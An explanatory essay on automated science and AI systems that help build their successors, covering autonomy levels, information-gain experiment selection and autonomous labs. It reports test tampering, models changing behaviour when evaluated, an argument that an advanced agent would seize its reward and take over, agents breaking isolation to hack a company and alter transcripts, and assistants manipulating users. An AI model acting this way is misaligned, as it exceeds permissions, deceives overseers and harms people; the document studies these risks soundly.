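# Automated science and AI systems that build their successors: capabilities, risks and timing

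## What automated science is and how AI systems are made

Automated science is research in which machines do work that scientists would otherwise do, such as proposing explanations, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Software has done parts of this work since the 1960s. More recently, general-purpose AI models have learned to read papers, write code and operate instruments, and AI research is one of the fields they now work in. An AI system that does AI research helps to produce the next AI system, which may then take over its work.

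### The research cycle

Experimental research is a cycle. Suppose a biologist wants to know which gene allows yeast to make a certain enzyme. She hypothesizes that a particular gene is responsible, removes it, grows the altered yeast beside ordinary yeast and measures how well each grows. If the altered yeast grows normally, she tries another gene. If it dies where she expected it to live, the result may lead her to a better question.

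A machine can take over a single step of this cycle. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, saves biologists much slow laboratory work but does no other step. The computer scientist Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, does not count such prediction as scientific autonomy, because people still define the problem, choose the training data and set the measure of success. He reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, interpret the results and revise the hypotheses. A language model does not qualify just because it writes a research paper.

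A system can carry out every step of a research project without choosing the question. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a system that starts from a question a person has written, together with its scope, the earlier literature and limits on resources. Software then forms hypotheses, runs code, weighs the evidence and drafts a manuscript, and it sends the project back a stage when the evidence falls short. Yao and colleagues write that existing systems in general solve consequential tasks within bounded domains but "do not decide which question matters".

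That seems fair for large questions, but questions vary in size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own research, gives three examples from an engineer's career. A newcomer is asked to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A system that picks its own next experiment is choosing a mid-sized question, within limits that someone else set. King's definition of a self-driving laboratory, or autonomous laboratory, includes such limits, because the laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments "within a defined experimental domain". When a system's makers call it autonomous, it helps to find out who set its limits and how wide they are.

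### From robot scientists to language models

The earliest programs analysed data that people had gathered. In the 1960s and 1970s DENDRAL, built at Stanford, inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data, and the later BACON programs rediscovered known laws by searching tables of numbers for equations. According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's own group later built two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve. Adam, described in papers of 2004 and 2009, studied the function of yeast genes. It represented rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to make novel discoveries this way. Eve, which followed in 2015, screened compounds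 for early-stage drug discovery and put more emphasis on efficient search. It worked in a closed loop, using each round of results to choose what to test next. In 2023 Coscientist used language models to search the web and technical documentation, write code and control automated equipment for chemistry tasks. Adam needed biological knowledge written in formal logic, but a language model has broad knowledge from its training and takes instructions in English, so the same model can be used in a yeast laboratory and a battery laboratory.

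### How a frontier model is made

AI research follows the same cycle, with experiments run in data centres. Researchers usually study a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights automatically. Companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies.

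To build a model, engineers first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and often add material written by other models. They then pre-train the model, which can occupy many thousands of chips for months. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned a great deal about language, facts and programming. At that point it can continue text but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

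Post-training changes that by having the model attempt tasks, scoring each attempt with a reward signal, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests, or another model acting as judge. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes companies using such judges at massive scale, both to grade solutions and to filter training data. Models practise in environments, which are simulated settings where their performance on a task is scored. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have built himself.

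The company then evaluates the model by testing what it can do, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how it behaves without exact instructions. Staff often start using the model in their own work before the public can, which is called internal deployment. One of the first uses of a new frontier model may therefore be to help develop the next one. Public release is the last step, though the company may decide against it.

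Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much of AI research AI does, lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI considered sorting the work by training stage but decided against it, partly because some jobs, such as writing code for experiments, occur at every stage. Toner and colleagues divide the work more roughly, between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write the code, monitor the runs, find bugs and build datasets. Breakthroughs are rare in either job, and Anthropic says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Nearly all of this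 work happens on computers, so an AI system can take part without robotics.

### Agents and misalignment

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code, web access or instruments, whereas a chatbot stops after it answers. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the output goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit. According to Anthropic, its staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots into their text editors between 2023 and 2025. They then began using coding agents that could write and edit entire files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

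An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that its developers did not intend. This can happen even when developers are careful, because they do not write a frontier model's goals line by line. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and the score only approximates what the developers want. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to write good code, but it can also learn to tamper with the tests, and the score alone will not reveal the difference. Toner and colleagues note that malicious actors could also deliberately give a model an unwanted goal.

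Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, that these companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. They add that evaluations are less reassuring than they once were because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The damage a misaligned system can do depends on what it can access. A chatbot can give a bad answer, but an agent with an employee's permissions may be able to alter training data or the tests that a later model will have to pass.

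### Automation levels

A company that says it uses AI for research could mean almost anything. Epoch AI therefore rates each task on its list from 0 to 5, and Pistillo and colleagues call the same steps AL0 to AL5, for automation level. The right-hand column below shows what each level would look like for one task, finding out why a training run keeps crashing.

| Level | Who does what | The crashing run |
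|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups or brainstorming | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs and names likely causes; the engineer investigates them |
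| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer chooses which causes to test; an agent writes and runs the tests; the engineer decides what they mean |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for the cause; an agent isolates it and proposes a repair; the engineer approves it |
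| AL5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run |

Anthropic reports a case close to AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was triggering the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two to three days.

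Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. Each rating also applies to a single task, which makes averages hard to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for the figure that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. An average like that can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. A high level also doesn't determine who holds authority. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting, the choice of research questions and experiments, from authorization, the approval of steps whose effects would be severe or hard to undo, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. A company could let agents set directions for months and still require human approval before each large run.

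Physical science has its own autonomy scales, and Level 5 on one of them means something different from AL5. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) proposes a scale for large shared research facilities. At its Level 5, the system forms the hypothesis, runs the experiment and updates its physical model without human intervention. An agent could reach AL5 at restarting crashed runs without ever forming a scientific hypothesis. The paper treats Level 5 as an aspiration for chemistry laboratories that run their own equipment, but as an unacceptable risk at national facilities with many users, where a failed experiment costs too much.

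### Choosing data, running experiments, building successors

Discussions of self-improving AI tend to conflate three activities, though a system can do any one of them without the others. For example, a group of chemists might be looking for a solid material to replace the flammable liquid in lithium batteries. Their AI system includes a model that predicts how well a compound will conduct lithium.

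The system might only choose which data to collect. It goes through 50,000 candidate compounds and picks the 200 whose predicted values are least certain. Technicians make and measure those compounds, and the chemists retrain the model on the results.

The chemists could also write the list of 200 themselves and leave the experiments to the system. The system directs robots that weigh the powders, fire them and measure the pellets, and it lowers the furnace temperature when samples crack. The results go into a table for the chemists to read, and no model is trained on them.

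In another version of the project, the system only helps to build its successor. It drafts a design for a better prediction model and writes the training code. Engineers run that code on a dataset they chose beforehand, check the new model and replace the old one with it. The old system shapes its successor through the design and code, even though it selects no data and runs no experiments.

A group can combine all three, and with frontier models this is easy because the data, the experiments and the successor all sit on the same kind of computer. If each successor is also better than its predecessor at building successors, the process is recursive self-improvement, which in its full form needs no human involvement. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, was already speculating about this kind of "intelligence explosion" in 1964, before any of the systems described here existed.

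## Choosing what data to learn from

A system seeks data when it chooses what to observe next based on how much it expects to learn, whether or not it trains a new model on the result. The battery system that picks 200 compounds out of 50,000 for technicians to measure does this. Claude did it too when it tested one cluster setting at a time to find out why training jobs were crashing.

Most training is passive, meaning that people pick the data. During pre-training, a frontier model learns from text that engineers have gathered, and it would receive the same text in the same order regardless of what it had yet to learn.

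A model produces synthetic data without any new observations. If the battery model generates predictions for 10,000 compounds and then trains on them, it gains more examples but no new information about lithium. A separate check that removes wrong predictions does add some information, which is one reason companies filter their models' output.

Learning by trial and error against a checkable reward, as in post-training, comes closer to data-seeking. When a model practises on mathematics problems that a program marks, its behaviour affects what it learns from, but it attempts each problem in order to solve it. A data-seeking system might attempt a problem it will probably fail, because the failure would show which of two methods is unsound.

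### The supply of human data

Developers have a practical reason to want systems that find their own data. Frontier models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of AI progress beyond 2028. Expert demonstrations may not fill the gap, since people may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

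In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around the shortage of data with synthetic data and fast automatic checks. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how widely this will work. An AI agent can quickly test a change to training code, but in biology it may have to wait for results from the physical world, which are slower, noisier and more expensive to get. The need for such data could therefore slow self-improvement.

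David Silver, the researcher behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by reward, as in the mathematics example), want AI systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability this way. An agent's data improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reached, whereas a collection of human text stays the same however good the model gets. They expect experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

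They also wrote that progress driven "solely by supervised learning from human data is demonstrably slowing", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. AI progress as a whole has stayed fast since then, but this is only weak evidence against their claim, because much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from models learning from their own attempts.

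Both men now have companies that depend on the idea. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data, which other companies now rely on, "a big mistake".

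Experience is a broader idea than data-seeking. A program that plays a million games against a fixed opponent gains experience without choosing any game for what it would learn. The lack of choice hardly matters when games take almost no time or compute, but it matters a great deal when each observation takes a technician two days.

### What a test is worth

The usual way to rank possible tests is by expected information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty a test should remove on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If the hypotheses h have probabilities p, their entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a hypothesis known for certain has an entropy of 0. For a test a with possible results y,

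EIG(a) = H(h) − Σ P(y | a) · H(h | y, a)

where the sum runs over the possible results. To work it out, take the present uncertainty, calculate how much would remain after each result, average those remainders by how likely each result is, and subtract.

Suppose batches of a battery material keep failing, and the system considers damp powder and an overheated furnace equally likely causes. A quick inspection identifies the right cause 90% of the time. Either result makes one cause 90% likely, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Heating a sealed sample until it decomposes always identifies the cause, so it gains the full bit, but the vessel may burst.

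| Choice | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| Inspect once | 0.53 bits |
| Inspect twice | 0.74 bits |
| Inspect three times | 0.86 bits |
| Heat the sealed sample | 1.00 bit |

A careful chemist would probably inspect three times and stop. A system that ranks tests by information gain alone would pick the sealed sample no matter how many inspections it could run, because the information from repeated inspections approaches 1 bit without reaching it. The figures assume that each inspection errs independently of the others.

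The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for the hazard. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) scores a possible experiment by what it would add to prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty, with separate terms for cost and risk. In the battery example, the penalty has to exceed 0.47 bits for a single inspection to score highest. If the vessel bursts one time in a hundred, each burst must count as a loss of more than 47 bits. Information theory can't determine the right penalty, so someone has to decide how many bits an injury is worth. The system also needs to know how often vessels burst, and it should learn this without bursting them.

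Many systems use a rule that takes less computation than expected information gain. The battery system picks the compounds whose predicted values are least certain. This works unless a compound gives a different reading every time. The prediction for that compound stays uncertain however often technicians measure it, so the system keeps selecting it. Expected information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain after the measurement.

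### Why a system with goals would look for information

So far the designers have told the system to look for information. A system with some quite different goal may do so anyway. I. J. Good, the early theorist of the intelligence explosion, published a short proof in 1967 that explains why. Suppose an agent chooses whatever it expects to turn out best, and it can make a free observation before choosing. Good proved that it never expects to do worse by looking first. In the notation of Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, with hypotheses Hᵢ, possible observations Eₖ, and uᵢⱼ for the value of act j if hypothesis i is true,

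Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is the value of observing first and then choosing the best act given the observation. The agent could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done anyway, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger whenever some possible observation would change the choice. Torsell traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

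In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins or loses a dollar on a racehorse. If the horse has an even chance of winning, betting is worth nothing on average, the same as not betting. But the bettor can do better if a tipster who is right 90% of the time offers her a free forecast. Half the time he predicts a win, and the bet is then worth 80 cents on average. The other half, he predicts a loss and she doesn't bet. The forecast is therefore worth 40 cents to her on average, because it helps her decide whether to bet.

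The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued more broadly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design, whatever their goals, will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, goal-seeking systems would tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four drives in self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Information is not on the list, but Good's theorem gives a reason to treat useful data as a resource.

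Good's theorem has conditions, however, and the most important is that the information must be free. Ahmed and Salow explain that "free" rules out anything the agent considers a cost. If the agent's goal gives no weight to a burst vessel, the sealed-sample test counts as free, so under the theorem the agent should run it. Gregory Wheeler argues that supposed exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. That defends the mathematics, but it does not protect the technician beside the vessel if the cost is hidden from the agent too.

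Making an observation must also not change what the agent is betting on. A doctor can read a thermometer without changing the patient's fever, but a pollster who asks leading questions may change the opinions she is trying to measure.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A person glancing at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. If it points to an even number, the glance favours odd. Suppose she is offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. After looking, she always buys the losing bet, whereas without looking she would buy neither. Philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this, but the example depends on something fairly ordinary, an observer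 who cannot tell exactly what she has observed. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts the chance of rain only somewhere between 30% and 60%.

### An agent that tests its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would also test where its reward comes from, and then take control of the source. Cohen set out the steps of the argument in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

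In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number on the box and the number the camera sees have always been the same, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees, regardless of the state of the world.

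The argument needs six premises.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. The main objection, which the interviewer takes from a post by Alex Turner, is that reward is what training uses to adjust an agent, and the resulting agent need not want reward or even know about it. Cohen replies with an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can do well only by working out what counts as success in each and pursuing it, and it could tamper with whatever observation it relies on for that. Critics answer that knowing what produces reward is different from wanting it, as people show when they turn down a drug they expect to enjoy.

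2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing its hypotheses. This is where Good's reasoning comes in. Cohen does not think the premise has to hold, and he has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless developers make a special effort.

3. The agent does not find the camera explanation far less plausible than the box explanation. For a chess program it would, because "winning is rewarded" is much simpler than a theory involving a planet, a computer and a scoreboard that someone could alter. An agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers gets the second theory almost for free. The interviewers suggested showing the agent examples of the paper trick and marking them as wrong. Cohen pointed out that the agent could conclude that reward is what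 the camera sees unless someone presses the correction button. Enough such complications might make the camera explanation too unwieldy to consider, and he would like researchers to find out.

4. The test is cheap. It usually would be for a clever agent with a long future. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has less reason to spend one on an experiment, so a sufficiently short-sighted agent should escape the argument.

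5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward. Cohen means taking over the world, since people would switch off an agent that they caught doing anything less. He thinks such a course probably exists if the agent has enough kinds of action available. One of his interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed.

6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat weaker opponents, including people, if winning is possible. Other AI systems might stand guard, but Cohen expects the agent to offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for their help, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. That reply assumes that the guards satisfy the earlier premises themselves. A guard that cares only about its next few rewards would have little use for the offer.

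If all six hold, an agent that is nearly certain of its reward can still cut the risk of an interruption from one in a million to one in ten million, perhaps by building defences against comets. Those defences would use energy that people need to grow food. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

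The first premise looks weakest for today's language models, because it is unclear whether training makes reward their goal at all. Models that tamper with their tests show, though, that training can lead a model to pursue a score, at least within a single task. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over, since people would shut them down. But a model that rewrites a test may collect its reward before anyone checks, so small-scale tampering doesn't require the lasting control that the full argument does.

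### Exploring without causing harm

The general problem, which researchers call safe exploration, is how to learn about an environment without doing serious damage along the way. Trial and error alone cannot solve it, because an environment may contain traps, which are actions that do permanent damage. No learning method succeeds in every conceivable environment, since a trap may be impossible to recognize beforehand. An agent therefore needs outside help, such as a list of permitted actions, a simulator, or a human mentor who takes over the exploring and steps back as the agent learns.

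Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to keep an agent from seizing its reward, and several of them also make it explore less:

- Myopia makes the agent care only about the near future.
- Imitation learning has it copy what a person would do.
- Quantilization has it choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take, so that it rarely lands on the one extreme action that scores highest.
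- Risk aversion steers it away from actions that could plausibly go very badly.
- Inverse reinforcement learning has it work out the goal from human behaviour.

They have concerns about all five. In the battery example, a system that imitates chemists would inspect three times because chemists do, and it would learn 0.14 bits less than it would from the sealed sample. That loss is worth accepting here, though an imitator would also miss a safe test that no chemist had thought of. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would go further and have no goals of its own to explore for.

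### A menu, a locked file and a person

Suppose a self-driving laboratory picks its next reaction from a list of forty that chemists have approved. If it picks the one whose result would be most informative, it is seeking data, even though it cannot go outside the list. Safety then depends on the people who wrote the list. They may have checked each reaction separately and overlooked two that are harmless alone but whose chemicals react badly with each other if the vessel isn't cleaned between runs.

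Suppose a system is studying a drug's side effects, and a hospital has records that would settle the question but hasn't given the system permission to read them. Trying to read them is a way of seeking data, just as choosing a reaction is. Reading a file takes little time and breaks no equipment, so the system would count almost nothing against doing it. Developers could add a penalty for violating privacy, but a sufficiently informative file would outweigh it. Permission works better as a hard limit. The system can ask the hospital for access, or report that it could not answer the question.

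Agents have already crossed such a limit. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. The incident does not show that the agents ranked information by what they would learn from it. They may have just wanted whatever would help them finish the task.

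An experiment on a person can change the preferences it is meant to measure. An assistant might alternate between blunt and gentle criticism to find out which a user prefers, and few users would mind. It might also falsely tell a user that her job is at risk, because her reaction would reveal a lot about what she values. The second experiment could easily have the higher information gain, but it violates Good's condition that observation must not change the facts, since a frightened person may come to value security more than she did before.

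An assistant rewarded for satisfying preferences has a further reason to change them, because some are easier to satisfy than others. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* notes that earlier research identified the danger of agents manipulating people for higher reward. It adds that where several assistants work alongside people, each may have an incentive to manipulate what the others learn to value, to change how those assistants behave. An assistant's accuracy at predicting its user would rise whether it had learned her preferences or altered them, so to detect manipulation, developers would have to compare her with similar people who had never used it.

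## Running experiments in a physical laboratory

An autonomous laboratory needs a good deal of software between the model that chooses an experiment and the machines that carry it out. A chemist can ask a colleague to add a little more magnesium and expect a sensible result, but a robot's instructions must specify the plate, the well and the volume in billionths of a litre.

### One turn of the closed loop

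Suppose a laboratory is looking for the mixture of ingredients that makes a protein most cheaply. Each turn of the loop has six steps.

1. The model designs a batch of mixtures. It has the goal, a list of the ingredients in stock and any earlier results, and it writes the design as a file in a fixed format.
2. Software checks the file before any robot moves. If a well should hold 20 microlitres (millionths of a litre) and the ingredients add up to 24, the software rejects the design. Some laboratories also run the commands in a simulation that tracks the liquid in every container.
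3. Control software turns the design into commands for each instrument and schedules them around other work.
4. Robots dispense the liquids, seal the plate and move it to an incubator.
5. An instrument measures the result. If the protein glows, the instrument compares the brightness of each well with samples of known concentration.
6. The measurements go back to the model, which interprets them and designs the next batch.

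The check in step 2 covers only what people thought to include. It can confirm that the robots can make a mixture, but a mixture that produces no protein could still pass.

### GPT-5 and the protein mixtures

OpenAI ran this loop with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose automated laboratory in Boston takes instructions through software. Smith, Wong and colleagues, who all work or have worked for one of the two companies, describe the study in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

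The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open *E. coli* bacteria and keep the liquid, called the lysate, that contains the protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much of it each mixture has made. GPT-5's objective was to minimize the cost per gram of protein.

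Each plate had 384 wells and held 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. A program built with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, checked that each design had the right layout, controls and number of copies, and that it used only available reagents in permitted volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Ginkgo's staff had already written the instrument protocols, so GPT-5 decided what went into the wells but not how the robots moved.

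The team later found fundamental flaws in only two of 480 plates. In one design, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well. Both designs had passed the check. The team then added a rule to prevent the first error.

The study had six rounds, and people changed the experiment along the way.

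| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Altered the reagent stocks to make measurements more consistent |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Gave GPT-5 the first results |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Switched to a different DNA template and a better lysate; gave GPT-5 web access, a computer, a rival laboratory's paper and more detailed data |
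| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a rubric that experts had written |

GPT-5 prompted some of these changes by noting that, in the first round, readings from copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stocks and stopped others from forming solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in their results, but OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000 on 580. The larger figures also appear in the preprint's discussion section, so the discrepancy did not start with the announcement. Neither document explains it. Both pairs of figures give about 62 mixtures per plate, which suggests that the larger count includes roughly a hundred extra plates, perhaps from follow-up tests or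 discarded runs. That would not explain why the mixtures in the six rounds add up to only 28,008 rather than 29,527.

### Who earned the 40%

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous benchmark of $698. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the benchmark, called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

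GPT-5 deserves some of the credit. Before it had access to the Stanford paper, it had suggested adding potassium phosphate, ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, all of which were important to Stanford's own savings. It also found that mixtures with spermidine, an inexpensive compound, tended to yield more. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without it. The mixtures could also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate spermidine's effect. Smith and colleagues call for further experiments to test GPT-5's explanations.

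But the gain can't be credited to the model alone. Performance jumped in round four, just after the team changed the DNA template, the lysate, the model's tools and the information it received. Smith and colleagues report no comparison runs that would separate these effects, such as GPT-5 with the old lysate, or an ordinary optimisation program with the new lysate and the ingredients from the Stanford paper.

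Using less lysate and DNA may account for about half of the total fall in cost, and GPT-5 did not have to discover that saving because the protocol set both amounts for the whole search. The two ingredients made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. Stanford's mixture was 30% lysate, while Ginkgo's standard recipe used 25% and about two-fifths less DNA. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that these reductions would have brought the cost down to about $560 per gram even at Stanford's yield. The yield could easily have dropped with less lysate, but it rose, and GPT-5's recipes may well have helped.

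People also made the measurement behind the headline figure. Robots searched for good mixtures in 384-well plates, but staff tested the best ones by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, the format Stanford had used. Tubes let in more oxygen and usually yield more protein. In the robots' plates, the $422-per-gram mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, against an estimated 0.25 for the benchmark. Another mixture, at $430 per gram, made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although results varied widely between replicates. The benchmark numbers came from the Stanford paper rather than a side-by-side test, which would have been more convincing.

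The recipe may not transfer well to other proteins. When the team tried one of its top mixtures on twelve others, six were visible on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the savings for only one protein in one cell-free system.

### Who is in charge in the newer laboratories

Four systems described in the autumn of 2026 automate different parts of laboratory work. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs experiments on DNA and RNA. The self-building laboratory at the University of Toronto develops the robot skills that an experiment needs. Google has connected an agent to a laboratory through a framework called VERID. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have updated Eve, Ross King's robot scientist from 2015.

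| System | Who set the goal | Who approved the plan | Who handled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Researchers | The format check, within protocols that staff wrote | Ginkgo's staff |
| AutoDNA | The user | AI agents, with a simulation to test the code | Agents corrected code; people helped with some equipment failures |
| Self-building laboratory | Researchers | A human operator | Prepared scripts first, then agents, then people |
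| Google's agent with VERID | Researchers | A simulation in the dye tests; staff in the protein work | The agent or an operator, depending on the fault |
| Eve | Researchers chose the field; Eve found questions within it | Chalmers does not say | Chalmers does not say |

### AutoDNA

In most autonomous laboratories, specialists program the instruments and then attach a model for particular tasks. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, preprint) describes AutoDNA, a system intended to let a model use any instrument from its manual. An agent reads the manual and reduces the instrument to a few simple operations, each described in ordinary language. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, the two operations are setting the temperature and starting the reaction.

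Other agents search the literature, check the reagent stocks, plan the experiment, propose improvements and schedule the hardware. When a user asked for a test to detect particular DNA sequences, the programming agent wrote code to close the tubes before heating them, although the request had not mentioned this step. It also found that it had left out a transfer step, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. After the agent corrected the code, the samples that AutoDNA identified as positive matched those that people had identified.

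AutoDNA then tried to improve a method of building DNA one letter at a time. The agents changed a washing buffer, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield per letter rose from 93% to 98%. Because losses multiply with each letter, this raises the expected share of complete eight-letter strands from about 56% to about 85%. The agents next shortened the reaction time, saw the yield slip to 97.8% and stopped. This yield is comparable to the best result that human experts had published.

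*Nature* published the finished study in November 2026. The longest experiment stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA, then sequenced them and recovered the message exactly. According to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet NetEase Technology, the experiment took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, or roughly one a minute for eight and a half days. During the run, people mainly cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system reminded them.

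That short list leaves out the work that came before. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved no work with cells or animals. Turner also quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who worries that a user sets up the operation "and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, who helped build AutoDNA, responded that the laboratory would need added safeguards, including explicit human authorization steps.

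### The self-building laboratory

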